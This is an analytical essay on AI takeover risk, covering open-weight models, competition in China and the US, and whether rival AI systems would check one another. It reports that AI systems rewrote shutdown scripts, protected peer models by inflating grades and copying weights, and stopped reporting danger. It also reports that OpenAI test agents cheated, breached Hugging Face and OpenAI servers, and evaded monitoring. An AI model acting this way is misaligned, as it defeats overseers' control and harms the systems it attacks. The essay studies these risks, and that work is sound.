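Chinese AI companies face the same kind of commercial pressure that leads American companies to hand work over to AI. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chinese start-ups compete for investors and staff, which Webster gives as one reason they release their models openly. They also have few advanced chips, which they have to divide between serving customers and training the next model.

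Chinese developers are also trying to automate AI research. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Thorbecke notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. But a company that slowed down for this reason could lose customers to hundreds of domestic competitors.

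The state even strengthens some of this competition, because buying AI to control the public helps private firms develop and sell more of it. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, only 14% of which had a public security contract. Two years after a firm won its first contract in an area with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including software for commercial customers.

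An autocracy with a market economy can lose human oversight in two ways at once. Its companies may drop human reviewers to keep up with one another, and its security services may use AI to replace officers whom the leadership does not trust. A state with only one AI developer would avoid the domestic competition, though it might still compete with other countries.

### How the two pressures compare

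| | Market competition | State hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers at many companies, each for their own | A ruler, minister or agency head |
| How fast oversight goes | In many steps, as AI improves and rivals drop their checks | Sometimes in one step, once the order comes |
| How widely one decision applies | To one company and the users of its products | To every office under the same authority |
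| How people can reverse it | Companies restore checks, at a cost to any that does so alone | The leadership gives a new order, or a court forces it to |

Many small steps can be as fast as one large one. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months, while the Australian government took about a year and a half to go from Cabinet approval to the full launch of Robodebt. But gradual change gives people more chances to notice a problem while it is small. After trialling Robodebt on 1,000 people, the government expanded it to 20,000 letters a week without correcting the errors from the trial.

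One company's decision can also spread widely if it sells its model to banks, newspapers and ministries. But its competitors' customers can still do something else, while Australian welfare recipients had no other welfare department to go to.

State hierarchies differ most from competitive industries in how people can undo a mistake. A head of government can restore human review across a whole state with one order, whereas no single company can restore it across an industry. This advantage of hierarchy depends on the leader hearing about the problem, wanting to fix it and not relying on the system at fault for advice. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time in 2017, but they did not until a court case forced them to. In a state where no court can overrule the leader, an AI that had won the leader's trust could avoid human review just by keeping that trust.

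Either kind of reversal also needs people who can take over the work again. Australia could cancel the debts and refund the money without reviewing every case by hand, but an army that had replaced most of its officers with machines would first have to recruit and train new officers. A company whose engineers no longer understood its code would face a similar problem.

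## Open-weight models in open and closed political systems

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, neither the developer nor a government can do much about the copies other people have downloaded. By contrast, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, and a government can cancel its own program. The strongest open-weight models come from China, an autocracy, while the leading companies in the United States keep the weights of their best models secret.

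### What a download changes

Customers of a closed model send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can screen the requests, monitor what the model does, repair faults and close accounts. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

Copying a model is easy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. But Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A bank, a government or a well-funded criminal group can afford that, but a hobbyist has to use smaller models.

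A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but any copies they keep will still work. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from everyone on the day it finds such a flaw.

A downloaded model also lacks some of the developer's protections. Training teaches models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training. The filters and monitors that a developer runs alongside the model, often called guardrails, are separate programs that stay on the developer's servers.

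Anyone with enough hardware can also train the model further. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Which of these changes matter for a takeover

Most warnings about open weights concern people who misuse them. For example, China's 2025 AI safety framework warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This risk differs from a takeover because a hacker who removes a model's safeguards still wants to control it, while in a takeover the model would be under nobody's control.

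For a takeover, it matters more that nobody can recall copies of an open model, because people would normally contain a misaligned model by shutting it down. One company can decide to shut down a closed model, but everyone who runs a copy of an open model has to decide separately. If 1,000 organizations ran the model and 99% of them deleted it after a warning, ten would still be running it.

A misaligned open-weight model could download its own weights from a public website, and would then need only computers to run on. A closed model would first have to copy its weights out of its company's data center, which security staff can try to prevent.

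The absence of a provider also matters for Harari's scenario, because if a dictator ran an open-weight model in his own palace, nobody outside would know what it advised him or be able to switch it off.

Further training can increase the risk of both misuse and takeover. Criminals use it to remove a model's refusals, and well-meaning users could accidentally damage a model's behavior when they adapt it to their own work. Each user who retrains a model adds another chance of failure, and most know far less about alignment than the company that built it. The main limit on the danger is that open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so for now a rogue copy would face defenders with better AI.

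### A model that rewrote its shutdown script

Developers build guardrails mainly to prevent misuse, but a recent test suggests that guardrails also restrain unwanted behavior by the model itself. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, commissioned the test from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. People who download the model get it without the guardrails.

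DeepSeek paid for the assessment, though the two sides agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say over the tests or the conclusions. A stronger reason for caution is that the model often seemed to recognize this kind of test. It might have behaved better than usual because it suspected someone was watching, or worse because it treated the exercise as a game.

The result doesn't prove that the model wanted to survive, either. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may remove a shutdown script as it would any other obstacle, though the motive makes little difference to somebody trying to switch it off.

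Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to do the other things a takeover would require, such as copying itself, improving itself or acting covertly over long periods. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes similar findings by a Chinese safety group in October. The group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, but had stronger safety controls than earlier versions.

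Guardrails also made the model much harder to misuse. When attackers kept adapting their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

Some AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

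### Why the leading open models are Chinese

Chinese AI companies have several reasons to give away their best technology, even though their government censors the internet. They compete for investors and staff, are short of chips, and want foreign customers. Webster points out that open models such as Alibaba's Qwen put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that their users may then buy Chinese cloud services. Open models also undercut the high prices of American companies.

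China's open-weight models also benefit the state by widening the market for Chinese AI chips and carrying Chinese technical standards to poorer countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, conclude that government support has contributed substantially to the success of these models, though it was not the only cause and may not last.

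The party also seems to have little to fear from open models at home. Webster thinks dissidents could hardly use one to organize a revolt, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get past several layers of identity checks and surveillance. On this view, those controls are part of why the party can tolerate open models.

American companies make their money by selling access to their models, and would lose much of it if competitors could run the same models. Safety is sometimes another reason not to release the weights. Shen (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but restricted it to selected American organizations because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

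The apparent paradox therefore probably reflects market position more than political systems. A leading company can charge for access, while one that is behind may gain more from attention and wide use. If Chinese developers caught up, they might close their models too. There are already small signs of this. The House committees report that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

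The open models are further behind on some measures than on others. In July, evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among model families on several general benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE's *China* (2026). At about the same time, an American and British government assessment that Webster cites found top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking.

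That gap soon narrowed. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier. If so, keeping a dangerous model closed delayed public access to a comparable one by about five months, and then anyone with enough hardware could run it. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it is little time to learn how to contain a misaligned model.

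### Chinese policy in 2026

In May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. Basic tools would need only registration, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. The proposal appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, according to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

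The same article reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits might apply only to future models. Officials were reportedly concerned about theft, national security and the possibility that Washington would use Mythos against China, rather than about misaligned AI. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that companies warned tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete abroad.

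On July 17, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference. He warned about loss of control and also urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The first of his four principles was openness, and the second was keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster disagrees with commentators who took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. He writes that Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, and have not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight models.

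The clearest official text is an October 16 proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The additions cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the list.

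金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the ministry's answers to reporters about its reasoning. The ministry said it wants to keep AI under human control and stop hostile groups from obtaining tools such as AI that writes malicious code. It would ban exports of such AI and require a license to export techniques for finding software flaws with AI. How widely the rules apply will depend largely on whether officials count a general-purpose model that can do these things as one of the listed technologies.

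New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, more or less as soon as a company files the paperwork. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet would need no export license, but installing one on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. A company might therefore get automatic permission to publish a model for everyone but have to apply for permission to install the same model at one foreign bank.

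This makes sense as support for an open-source industry, but it would do little to contain a misaligned model. An automatic license still gives the ministry a record of each release, and officials could later make it less automatic. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* called the rules "not the end of open weight". In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke likewise argued that Beijing was not stopping the flow of models abroad but was making clear that it could.

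### DeepSeek's conditions for open release

On December 3, a week after Concordia AI's assessment appeared, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy. A model that DeepSeek approves for its website now needs a separate approval before open release. Before publishing weights, the company will test the model without guardrails, because that is how other people will run it.

DeepSeek will sort each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

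| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyze the risks against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce them, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Also show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and keep written records |

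The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but the policy is voluntary and DeepSeek judges its own compliance. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins.

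The tiers depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at hacking than any other open model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot publishes a stronger one a month later, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 without having changed. The lower tier is reasonable for misuse, because criminals would already have a better tool. It makes less sense for misalignment, because the weaker model may have harmful goals even if the stronger one behaves well.

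The model that rewrote its shutdown script would probably fall into L1, the tier with the lightest conditions, because Concordia AI found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open models in every area. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model able to deceive people and one inclined to do so. But the tiers measure ability, so the usual safety assessment would have to catch a bad inclination.

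One company's caution also doesn't require other companies to be careful. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes an earlier open release that came with safety evaluations. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### American policy and the House report

The US government has encouraged open models too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the federal government should create a supportive environment for them, while leaving the choice between open and closed release to developers. It wanted American open models to become a global standard, much as Chinese officials want for theirs.

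After a seven-month investigation, House committees reported in November 2026 that American businesses widely use Chinese open models because these are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. They said the United States has no open alternative that can compete on price and performance. They also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their capabilities.

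This report comes from an interested party. One of the two committees exists to scrutinize China's ruling party, and the investigators consulted American AI developers, whose products compete with the Chinese ones. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei telecommunications equipment and say that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence". China's commerce ministry, in a reply carried by its English-language service, MOFCOM, says that similar charges by American officials rest on "various fabricated grounds".

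The first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", also reflects the committees' main concern. The report describes an attack on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the hacker used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. The hacker could have used an equally capable American open model just as effectively. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce dependence on Beijing, but the weights would be no easier to recall.

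The report is more useful on the practical problem of tracking models. Companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If one of these models turned out to be misaligned, many organizations would not know they were running it. The committees recommend that the government find out which models are in use. This would help contain a misaligned model wherever it came from.

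### Whether a government can stop a model from spreading

The events of 2026 suggest that democracies, and not only autocracies, can stop a dangerous model. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards.

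A democratic government thus took two of the most capable models of their day out of use with a single order, because Anthropic had kept the weights. Despite its power over Chinese companies, China's government could not do the same to Kimi K3. It could order Moonshot to remove the weights from its website, but copies would remain on computers worldwide. The October rules exempt technology that is already public partly for this reason, since a license requirement would come too late.

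After a model is released, the political system matters much less than whether the weights are public. It may matter more before release, because a Chinese company would have little hope of challenging an order from Beijing not to publish, while an American company could go to court. However, the June order shows that the American executive branch can also act fast.

Even Beijing would give up some of the influence and business that open models bring if it stopped a release. It could stop only Chinese developers, so companies elsewhere might fill the gap, perhaps with the American open models that the House committees want.

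Closed models can also spread. Thieves may steal the weights, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, which might pass on its flaws along with its abilities. Competitors can even do this without intending to. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said the web pages used to train an older model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

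### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking the company. They can study its internal workings as well as its answers, which could help them find a goal that the model conceals when it recognizes a test. They can also retrain it, as Nief and colleagues did in experiments on whether one model can pass a preference to another.

But publishing the weights does not guarantee that anyone will examine them closely. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's model over the internet and did not examine its internal workings. And if inspectors find a serious flaw after publication, the company can no longer withdraw the model. A company could instead give selected outsiders full access before release. This would bring many of the same benefits without the irreversible step, although the company would choose who got access.

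Defenders also gain from having their own models. DeepSeek argues that open weights let security teams run AI on their own computers and let programmers build new safety tools. In a commentary on the policy, *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？*, 硬件档案馆 (2026) adds that this reduces dependence on single points of failure. In the June shutdown, for example, everyone who relied on Fable lost it at once, while an organization with a downloaded model could have carried on.

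The same independence could matter in a takeover. If a misaligned closed model controlled the services that banks, newspapers and ministries depend on, any of them with a separate model could still check its work. This benefit probably outweighs the added takeover risk as long as open models are too weak to take over by themselves. Once one is strong enough, it matters much more that nobody can recall it, and a lag of five months leaves little time to notice the change.

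Open-weight models make institutions less dependent on a few companies only if the institutions choose different models. Each institution also has to install any fixes itself.

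## Whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check

If people are too slow to contain a misaligned AI, other AI systems might contain it. Where several companies have systems of similar strength, the others could detect and report one that tried to seize power, or defend the computers and money it tried to take. A country with a single AI system would not have this protection. If this argument is right, having more developers improves containment but also creates more chances of failure.

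### The argument for a balance of power

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a version of this argument for AI systems that answer questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that collusion among AI systems more intelligent than humans is fragile, contrary to the common worry that they would cover for one another and make it useless to have one check another. He suggests having several different systems propose answers and several others criticize them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception.

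He says collusion is harder when there are many systems, they have different histories and goals, they make one-off decisions that the others mostly can't see, they have little information about each other's circumstances, and the plot fails unless all of them join.

Collusion is much less likely to succeed if every system must join. Suppose each of five critics has an independent 80% chance of going along with a deception. The deception has a 33% chance of success if it needs all five, but a 94% chance if any three are enough. A false answer may need every critic's silence, while a takeover might need only enough systems to control most of the computing power. The remaining systems could still warn people, but might not be able to stop the takeover.

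Drexler also assumed that developers would give these systems no memory of earlier tasks and only the information they needed. But leading developers now supply long-lived agents that message one another and share files, as *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. Such a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because people can regulate interactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside an agent.

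Under one proposal, agents would trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously. Software would search trading records for signs of collusion, and automatic circuit breakers would pause trading when something looked wrong.

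Both proposals depend on people designing the contest carefully, and ordinary commercial rivalry involves little such design. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks could win out. They also acknowledge that agents are valuable largely because they can affect the outside world, which gives companies a reason to weaken the barriers around the market. Rivalry also doesn't give companies the right to inspect each other's systems. Anthropic has Claude review code that Claude writes, although a competitor's model might be a more independent reviewer.

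### What a balance of power needs

To keep one another in check, rival AI systems need similar capabilities and similar computing power. A much weaker system might not recognize what a stronger one was doing, and an equally clever one might lose to a rival running ten times as many copies. An open-weight model took five months to catch up with Mythos at hacking, and even that lag could be too long in a fast takeover.

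Having rival AI systems of similar strength does not help much if attacking is easier than defending. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a bank's software, while the bank's AI has to find and repair every one. Defenders also have to wait for people and factories. An AI that designed a vaccine within an hour of an engineered outbreak would still need months to get it to everyone.

Rivals can also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, but that has its own dangers. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and respond to any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, human officers decide whether to retaliate, but the faulty system misinforms them and the result is the same.

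People also have to know which AI to believe. Suppose that one agent in a thousand is misaligned, and that a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly accuses 1% of the others. Only about 8% of its accusations are correct. If a second monitor is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, an accusation made by both is correct 89% of the time. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 8%.

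This is why the systems need different flaws. People may not notice a shared flaw because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out, shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement. Deliberate lies make it even harder to judge which AI to believe. A misaligned AI has a reason to accuse honest ones, and a company has a commercial reason to believe the worst of a competitor's model.

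### How groups of AI systems fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into three types: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each could undermine a balance of power.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but take incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Defenders from rival companies could also get in each other's way, for example if one shut down a network that another was using to trace an intruder. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as models get better at communicating.

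Conflict here means that agents with partly different goals end up with a result worse than one they could all have accepted. In a test of 15 language models that shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute, even the best models preserved the resource only 54% of the time. Companies would also share the defense against a rogue AI, and each would prefer the others to pay for it.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete. After German gas stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The algorithms had probably learned that they earned more by not undercutting each other, though they may not have been instructed to collude. The markets had few sellers, who could see each other's prices and competed every day. Drexler says these are among the conditions that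 make collusion easier. Conflict and collusion may both get worse as AI becomes more capable, because they come from the agents' incentives and not from a lack of skill.

### Whether models report or protect one another

A balance of power also depends on AI systems telling people the truth about each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested this at a fictional AI company, where a model had to evaluate another model or manage its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers never asked the model to prevent that, and only let it learn about its past dealings with the other model. All eight models tested, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, protected the other model by inflating its marks, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere.

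Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded dishonestly unless they believed people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly rather than deceiving anyone, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

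Rates were highest in scenarios with a friendly history, but models also protected others that had been uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, does not know why. The models may have been playing a role or applying what they had learned about avoiding harm too broadly. Google DeepMind had found that models rarely tried to preserve themselves unless their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal, but Song said her team's instructions did not do this. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when the researchers ran the scenarios in software that companies use for real agents. These models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

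A separate experiment found more variety. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutting down themselves or another model. Some overrode the shutdown, some openly refused to take part, and at least one complied fully. A company could therefore test several models and choose a monitor that reports honestly. But the presence of another model made some of them protect themselves more. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown 1% of the time without another model present and 43% of the time with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%.

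Zarov and colleagues studied how training changes agents' willingness to report. They trained teams of up to nine agents and rewarded each team for its joint results. At ten points during training, they ran 30 trials of three scenarios, based on an incident in July 2026 in which agents coordinated and none alerted a human.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to humans early in training | Later in training |
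|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did so | In every trial | In at most 7% of trials |
| A company wants engineers to sign a false safety report | At least 99% of agents refused | By 68% of agents | Down to 36%, then back up to between 53% and 68% |
| Other agents urge them to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | In 77% of trials | In 0–3% of trials |

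The agents continued to behave well themselves but mostly stopped telling people about danger in two of the three scenarios. They usually still recognized the problem and considered reporting it. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they did not test that explanation. All the agents were copies of one fairly small model, so the experiment doesn't show how rival systems would behave. It does show that an AI system that behaves well may still fail to warn people about danger.

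Telling AI agents that they are being monitored may not do much to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that such warnings generally reduced collusion in market decisions only slightly. In one case, an agent colluded significantly more after learning that its reasoning would be monitored, though its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

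Developers could train agents to report misconduct by other agents. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the systems they work in should let them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseers that gain nothing from the work they watch, much like human market regulators. Both ideas seem sensible, but rewarding agents for reports could produce more false accusations. In the earlier example, if a monitor wrongly accused 5% of honest agents instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of its accusations would be correct.

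### A bad outcome that no AI system intended

Honest monitors would not help if there were no plot to report, as in Critch's main scenario, the Production Web. It begins when competing companies sell AI tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. The tools soon do nearly all the managers' work, and companies that refuse to use them fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, until they can operate together without anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payments.

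In this scenario, people are pleased at first because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so governments can no longer follow their activities. The firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can bring a convincing legal case against the firms, since consumers seem better off. By the time people understand that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

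In one of Critch's variations, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate as well and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter which company or machine carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off.

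In a faster version of this scenario, three automated organizations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. The organizations keep one another in check, but this does not help the people living there.

These are stories rather than forecasts, and one weakness is that shareholders whose AI really served them could tell it to stop before it used up their own drinking water. In Critch's scenario, nobody fully understands the firms' goals, so it depends on many slightly misaligned systems as well as strong competition. Better alignment would help, and Critch favors it alongside reducing competitive pressure. But stopping one firm would mostly shift business to its rivals, so even owners with obedient AI might need an agreement that covered all of them.

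A balance of power therefore protects better against one AI system trying to seize control than against gradual disempowerment, which competition helps cause. Autocracies would not necessarily escape it either. A ruler could order his country's firms to slow down, but if foreign economies kept growing, he would face the same choice as the strict governments in Critch's story.

### Running different models inside one state project

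A state with a single AI project could try to get the benefits of rivalry by training several models and having them check each other. In some ways, it could do this better than a market. Drexler's conditions suggest what it would gain and lose:

| What makes collusion harder | Rival companies | One project with several models |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems | Depends on how many firms can afford to compete | The project can train as many as its budget allows |
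| Different histories and goals | Separate staff and methods, though much of the training data is similar | Shared staff, data and methods, unless the project deliberately varies them |
| One-off decisions that others can't see | Hard to arrange when agents meet repeatedly online | The project can erase memories and separate the models |
| Little knowledge of each other's circumstances | Companies keep some secrets | The project can decide what each model knows |
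| One defector is enough to expose a plot | A warning can reach several companies and the public | A warning may reach only the project's leaders |

The project could also give its models equal computing power and let the critics read everything the others wrote, which competing companies would be reluctant to allow.

An autocracy would find it much harder to make the critics independent of its own leadership. Suppose five critics each have an independent 30% chance of detecting a dangerous model. The chance that at least one detects it is 83%. If there is a 40% chance that the project's director will ignore or suppress their findings, the chance of an effective warning falls to 50%, and no number of critics could raise it above 60%. The director might have ordinary reasons to suppress a warning, such as a deadline or fear of the ruler. All the models would also depend on the same computer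 administrators and security systems, so an AI that gained control of these could alter or switch off its critics.

Companies can suppress warnings about their own models too, but they can't easily silence a competitor. A state project could recover some of that independence by letting an outside body run the critics on separate computers, or by using models that other organizations had trained. Even an autocracy could download a foreign open-weight model to check its own, although the foreign model would probably be weaker.

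An autocrat would still have to decide which AI to believe when they disagreed, and he would have little help without a free press or independent experts. He might also come to depend on the AI that accused another as much as he had depended on the accused one, much as the emperor Tiberius escaped his prefect Sejanus but later fell to Sejanus's successor, Macro.

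## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and response

People or rival AI systems can contain a misaligned AI only after somebody notices it. In 2026, AI agents broke into company and government computers without anyone telling them to, which gives us some evidence of how quickly people notice and what they do next. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, these incidents involved all the leading AI companies and began with agents that the companies were using internally. People could still contain the agents, so the incidents were much less serious than a takeover.

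### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. The attack gained them nothing, because the scoring software did not run the check they were trying to beat.

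The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took login credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. On July 16, it said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told the police, but it did not know whose system was responsible. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

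On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on the company's network, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The agents had also spent six days breaking into OpenAI itself, a breach no outsider could have seen. They gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

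Hugging Face's investigation supports one argument for open-weight models, that defenders can use them when closed models block legitimate security work. The company wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading closed models, but their guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of days.

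The attack also offers some evidence on whether AI agents keep one another in check. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data, but none alerted a human.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

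OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the agents, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The people leading the repair did not realize that the agents had been communicating with one another, though another team had seen signs of it in May. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. Almost eight weeks passed between the first signs in May and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

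OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitors with hindsight.

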